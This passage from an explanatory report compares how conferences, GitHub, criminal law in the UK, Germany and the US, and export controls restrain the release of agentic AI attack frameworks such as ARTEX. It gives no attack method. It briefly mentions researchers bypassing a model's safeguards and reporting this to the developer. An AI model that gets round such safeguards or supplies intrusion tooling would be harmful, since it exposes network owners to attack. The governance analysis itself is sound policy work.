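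The other conferences ask for less. All six can reject a paper that doesn't meet their ethics requirements, but they differ in what they require:

| Item | Required of every paper by | Encouraged, or required in some cases, by |
|---|---|---|
| Titled ethics section | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P | ACM CCS, NDSS |
| Analysis of who is affected | USENIX Security | ACM CCS |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | USENIX Security, IEEE EuroS&P, NDSS | IEEE S&P, ACM CCS |
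| Steps to reduce harm | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P, ACM CCS, NDSS |
| Discussion of dual use | None | USENIX Security, ACM CCS |
| Ethics-board review | None | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS, NDSS |
| Private disclosure of vulnerabilities | None | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS, NDSS |

The sixth conference, ACM AsiaCCS, covers ethics in a sentence or two and imposes none of these requirements. None of the six requires papers to discuss dual use, the issue that matters most to the publication dispute, though reviewers could still raise it.

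Most of the audited papers would have failed the stricter rules. Only 37% had the titled section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P required, and only 7% explicitly weighed benefits against harms and explained the decision to go ahead. Most of the papers were written before the rules existed, and Happe and Cito treat these figures as a baseline for measuring later work.

USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. The organisers expect established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis and want authors and reviewers to concentrate on work with new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper, and the conference can reject a paper on those grounds. The change may save effort on harmless papers, but researchers who submit a risky attack tool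 can now leave out the appendix and hope that reviewers don't ask for one.

### Why an ethics statement may not change a release

Happe and Cito warn that the 2026 rules focus more on documentation than on mitigation, so the gap they found may persist. Authors can meet most of the requirements by describing who might be harmed. If they test their agent on an isolated network without human participants, they usually don't need an ethics review. If the agent only repeats known attacks, they have no new vulnerability to disclose.

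A team could build an agent that breaks into company networks, name the owners of those networks as possible victims, argue that cheaper testing outweighs the risk, and publish all its code. It would then have documented its reasoning, listed the remaining harm and explained its decision without changing the program the public receives. The rules make a difference only if reviewers reject the argument or if writing it down makes the team reconsider.

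Happe and Cito want conferences to ask explicitly how authors will release their code and how defenders can protect themselves. Under their checklist, authors would also explain how better models would change the analysis and tell the model's developer about any safeguards they bypassed. Happe and Cito recommend consulting an ethics board whenever an agent reaches its target over the public internet, because an accident could then affect someone who never agreed to the test.

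Conferences also push authors to release code, because other researchers need it to check results. In 2026, USENIX required authors to share the code and data needed to evaluate their paper, and made acceptance conditional on whatever they submitted staying public. Authors could withhold material if, for instance, attackers might use it before defences were in place, but they had to explain why. The policy therefore gave undecided authors a reason to publish.

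Read strictly, the 2026 rules also discouraged authors from showing dangerous code to reviewers, because anything they submitted had to remain public. In the 2027 rules, USENIX fixes this by asking authors to submit their code for confidential review if at all possible, and to state which parts they will not publish. It accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason for withholding code. Reviewers can then check a dangerous tool without it becoming public, which is gated release on a very small scale. The exception allows authors to withhold code but does not require them to.

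A conference can control only what appears in its own programme. USENIX lets authors post a preprint while their paper is under review, so the code may be public before any reviewer has read the ethics statement. If the paper is rejected, they can leave the preprint online and submit the paper elsewhere. Conferences have most influence over academics, whose careers depend on publication, and almost none over independent developers who release a tool without writing a paper.

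### When GitHub removes attack code

GitHub's policy on attack code grew out of a 2021 dispute that began when GitHub removed a demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Exchange, the email server software made by its owner, Microsoft. According to SecurityWeek, critics objected that GitHub had left similar exploits online when they targeted other companies' products, while other experts pointed out that it had removed some exploits for other companies' products too.

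GitHub proposed a ban on malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". After a month of public discussion, it adopted a revised policy intended to welcome dual-use security research, which it announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

Under its current policy, GitHub allows people to publish dual-use code and assumes that they mean well. It prohibits using the site directly in unlawful attacks, for example to deliver malicious programs or control infected computers. It may also restrict dual-use code in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", if an ongoing attack is using GitHub itself to distribute the code.

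When GitHub restricts a project, it usually requires people to log in before they can see it. It disables or removes a project only as a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where feasible, and lets owners appeal. It says it does not aim to permanently purge any particular dual-use code, or copies of it, from the site.

These rules address a narrower problem than the one that worries opponents of open publication. If malware fetches a component from GitHub each time it infects a computer, a login page can interrupt the attack. But an intruder who downloads a framework once and runs it from a private server no longer depends on GitHub, and anyone can open an account and log in. Even extensive misuse of ARTEX would not clearly meet the conditions for removal, although the wording GitHub first proposed might have covered it. The original project's developer took it down.

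GitHub could do more than an author to withdraw published code, because it can disable any fork on its servers. One good reason for GitHub to show restraint is that its owner, Microsoft, sells software that many exploits target. If GitHub removed attack code more freely, researchers might suspect it of protecting Microsoft's products instead of the public.

GitHub recommends that repository owners describe potentially harmful content in a disclaimer and give a contact for abuse complaints, but it requires neither. It treats npm, its registry of ready-to-install JavaScript packages, differently because it considers npm a place to install and run code, not to do research. A tool that is acceptable as source code on GitHub may therefore be more likely to be removed from npm.

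### Criminal law and the supplier's intent

Criminal law also covers developers who never submit a paper or use GitHub. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in the UK, Germany and the US. They differ more in how they treat a person who only supplies the tool, and in what prosecutors must prove about that person's intentions.

| Country | Main rule for suppliers | What the supplier must have intended or believed |
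|---|---|---|
| UK | Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Intended a computer crime, or believed that one was likely |
| Germany | Section 202c of the Criminal Code | Intended to prepare a computer crime, with a program made for that purpose |
| US | No general offence of supplying hacking tools; mainly aiding and abetting, or conspiracy | Usually, intended to help someone commit a crime |

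The UK has the broadest rule. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits making, adapting or supplying a program with the intention that someone will use it for a computer crime. It also prohibits supplying one "believing that it is likely to be used" for such a crime. This could apply to an author who wants only to help defenders but expects criminals to use the tool as well. The maximum sentence for either offence is two years in prison.

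Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, makes such a prosecution less likely. It tells prosecutors to consider whether the developer made the program solely for crime, whether legitimate users have widely adopted it, and whether it is sold through legitimate channels. These factors would generally favour garak or PyRIT. A new agentic framework with few known legitimate users would be harder to defend on these grounds.

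Germany's section 202c caused similar concern when it took effect in 2007. It covers anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. Security professionals feared it would cover their testing tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed complaints from three people affected, but its reasoning largely reassured the profession.

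The court held that a program is not illegal merely because it is suitable for crime. Its developer must have created or altered it for that purpose, and there must be outward evidence of this, for instance in the program's design or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Someone who obtains malware for an authorised test also lacks the required intent to prepare a crime.

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, criminalises unauthorised access, deliberate damage by malicious code and fraudulent trade in passwords. It contains no general ban on publishing attack software. Prosecutors therefore usually have to show that a supplier of such software meant to help commit a crime.

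Taylor Huddleston sold NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely. Legitimate administrators use such programs too, but Huddleston admitted that he intended buyers to use his maliciously. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and was sentenced to almost three years in prison. A US ban on merely publishing code would face a further obstacle, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the constitutional right to free speech protects computer source code.

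The differences matter most when a developer learns of misuse after release. Suppose a developer publishes a framework for authorised testing, later reads that criminals are using it, and then releases an improved version. In the UK, prosecutors could argue that the developer now believed criminal use was likely, though a court would have to decide what counts as likely. In Germany, the developer's original purpose would still count in their favour, unless they had changed the program to suit criminals. In the US, knowing that some strangers will misuse a public tool would not normally show an intention to help them.

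In all three countries, an authorised-use notice or a licence that restricts use can support the author's account of their intentions, but neither is conclusive.

Even a clear law can be hard to enforce. Investigators have to identify the author, who may use a pseudonym or live in a country that won't cooperate. A conviction could deter other people from supplying tools to criminals, but it would not remove the copies criminals already have. Uncertainty about what counts as "likely" misuse may deter cautious researchers more than criminals.

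### Export controls

Governments also regulate the sale and transfer of some attack software across borders. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, added rules on intrusion software. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 contains similar controls.

Happe and colleagues note that critics blamed the Wassenaar rules for hindering ordinary security work, such as sharing information about vulnerabilities with colleagues abroad. The rules also affected international bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. After researchers and major companies protested between 2015 and 2017, the US declined to implement the rules as originally written. Later changes narrowed their scope to allow harmless security activities.

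The Wassenaar and EU export controls generally exempt software in the public domain, meaning software that people can obtain and pass on without restriction. A company that offers an attack tool only to selected foreign customers may therefore need an export licence, while a developer who publishes similar code openly may not. The controls can reinforce a vendor's checks on its buyers, but they do little to restrain open publication and might even make it the simpler option.

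### How far each body's power extends

| Body | What it can enforce | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|
| Conference | It can reject a paper or demand an explanation of what the authors will release | It cannot remove preprints or control people who never submit a paper |
| GitHub | It can require a login, or disable projects and forks on its own site | It cannot reach private copies or other hosts, and its policy rarely supports removal |
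| Criminal courts | They can punish a supplier who had the necessary intention or belief | They depend on investigators finding the supplier, and cannot recall copies |
| Export authorities | They can require a licence for some transfers abroad | They generally have little control over code that anyone can download |

A developer can avoid all four restraints by releasing an agentic framework under a pseudonym, stating that it is for authorised testing, and making it free to everyone. ARTEX first appeared this way. Attackers who use the framework still commit crimes, but nobody outside the project has to approve its release.

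Happe and colleagues suggest borrowing a stricter check from biology. Research institutions would have boards that assess how a new attack system might spread and be misused before anyone publishes it, and controls would tighten with the danger, like the safety levels for biological laboratories. Such a board could forbid a release, whereas a conference may only ask the authors to justify it.

The comparison with biology also shows a weakness in the proposal. A biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits how many people can misuse published research, but Happe and colleagues point out that using a ready-made language model costs very little. Many more people can therefore build or adapt an attack framework, and most of them do not work for an institution that could set up such a board.
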